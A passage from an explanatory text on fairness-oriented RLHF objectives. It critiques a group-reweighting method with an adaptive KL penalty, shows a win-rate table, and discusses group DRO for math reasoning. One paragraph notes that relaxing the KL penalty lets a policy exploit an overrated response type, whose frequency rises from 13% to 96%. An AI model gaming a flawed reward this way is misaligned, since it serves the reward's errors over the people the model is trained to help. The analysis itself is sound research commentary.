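If the groups are the same size and their returns differ by $\Delta$, this objective multiplies the weaker group's weight by $1 + \lambda\Delta$ and the stronger group's by $1 - \lambda\Delta$. With $\Delta = 2$ and $\lambda = 0.01$, as in the main experiments, these factors are 1.02 and 0.98, so the correction is very mild. With $\lambda = 1$ they are 3 and −1, so the objective would increase if the policy did worse on the stronger group. When tested at $\lambda = 1$, the method lost more comparisons than it won on two of three tasks.

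In a second change, Zheng and colleagues multiply the KL penalty by the probability that a response belongs to the high-return group, which gives the policy more freedom on hard cases. They trained 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 models and had GPT-4 compare their answers with those of models trained using PPO with an ordinary KL penalty. The table shows the percentage of wins minus the percentage of losses.

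| Method | Harmful prompts | Helpfulness prompts | Summaries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full method | +14.5 | +22.8 | +16.4 |
| Without the adaptive KL penalty | +6.7 | +15.4 | +8.4 |
| Group DRO on the inferred groups | +9.3 | +7.3 | +3.1 |

The full method beat group DRO on all three tasks. But if the group DRO version used an ordinary KL penalty, the fairer comparison is with the method in the second row, which group DRO slightly beat on harmful prompts. Zheng and colleagues' significance test is also a poor guide, because it assumes that equally good methods would each win, tie and lose a third of the time. Two nearly identical policies would mostly tie, so the test would report a significant difference between them.

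These are overall win rates, so they don't show whether the worst group improved. The groups also don't correspond to groups of people. If the reward model scored every Hindi response higher by a constant amount, most Hindi responses could fall in the high-return group and most English ones in the low-return group, even if the policy served speakers of both languages equally well.

The method also depends on the reward being accurate in the hard cases. If a reward model misranks answers for speakers of a dialect, giving their prompts more weight makes the policy learn the wrong ranking faster. Relaxing the KL penalty adds to the risk. In the earlier example with one overrated kind of response, halving β raised the frequency of those responses from 13% to 96%.

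This problem is smaller when a program can check the answers, because a low score then means that the policy failed and can't be a reward model's mistake. Panaganti and colleagues applied group DRO to mathematical reasoning, with correctness as the reward. They group problems by how often the policy has recently solved them, and update the groups as it improves. One version gives more weight to groups with persistently high loss, and the other gives harder groups more attempts per problem without raising the average number. On Qwen3 models with 1.7 to 8 billion parameters, the two versions raised the share of problems solved within eight attempts by about 10% on average, relative to the usual method.
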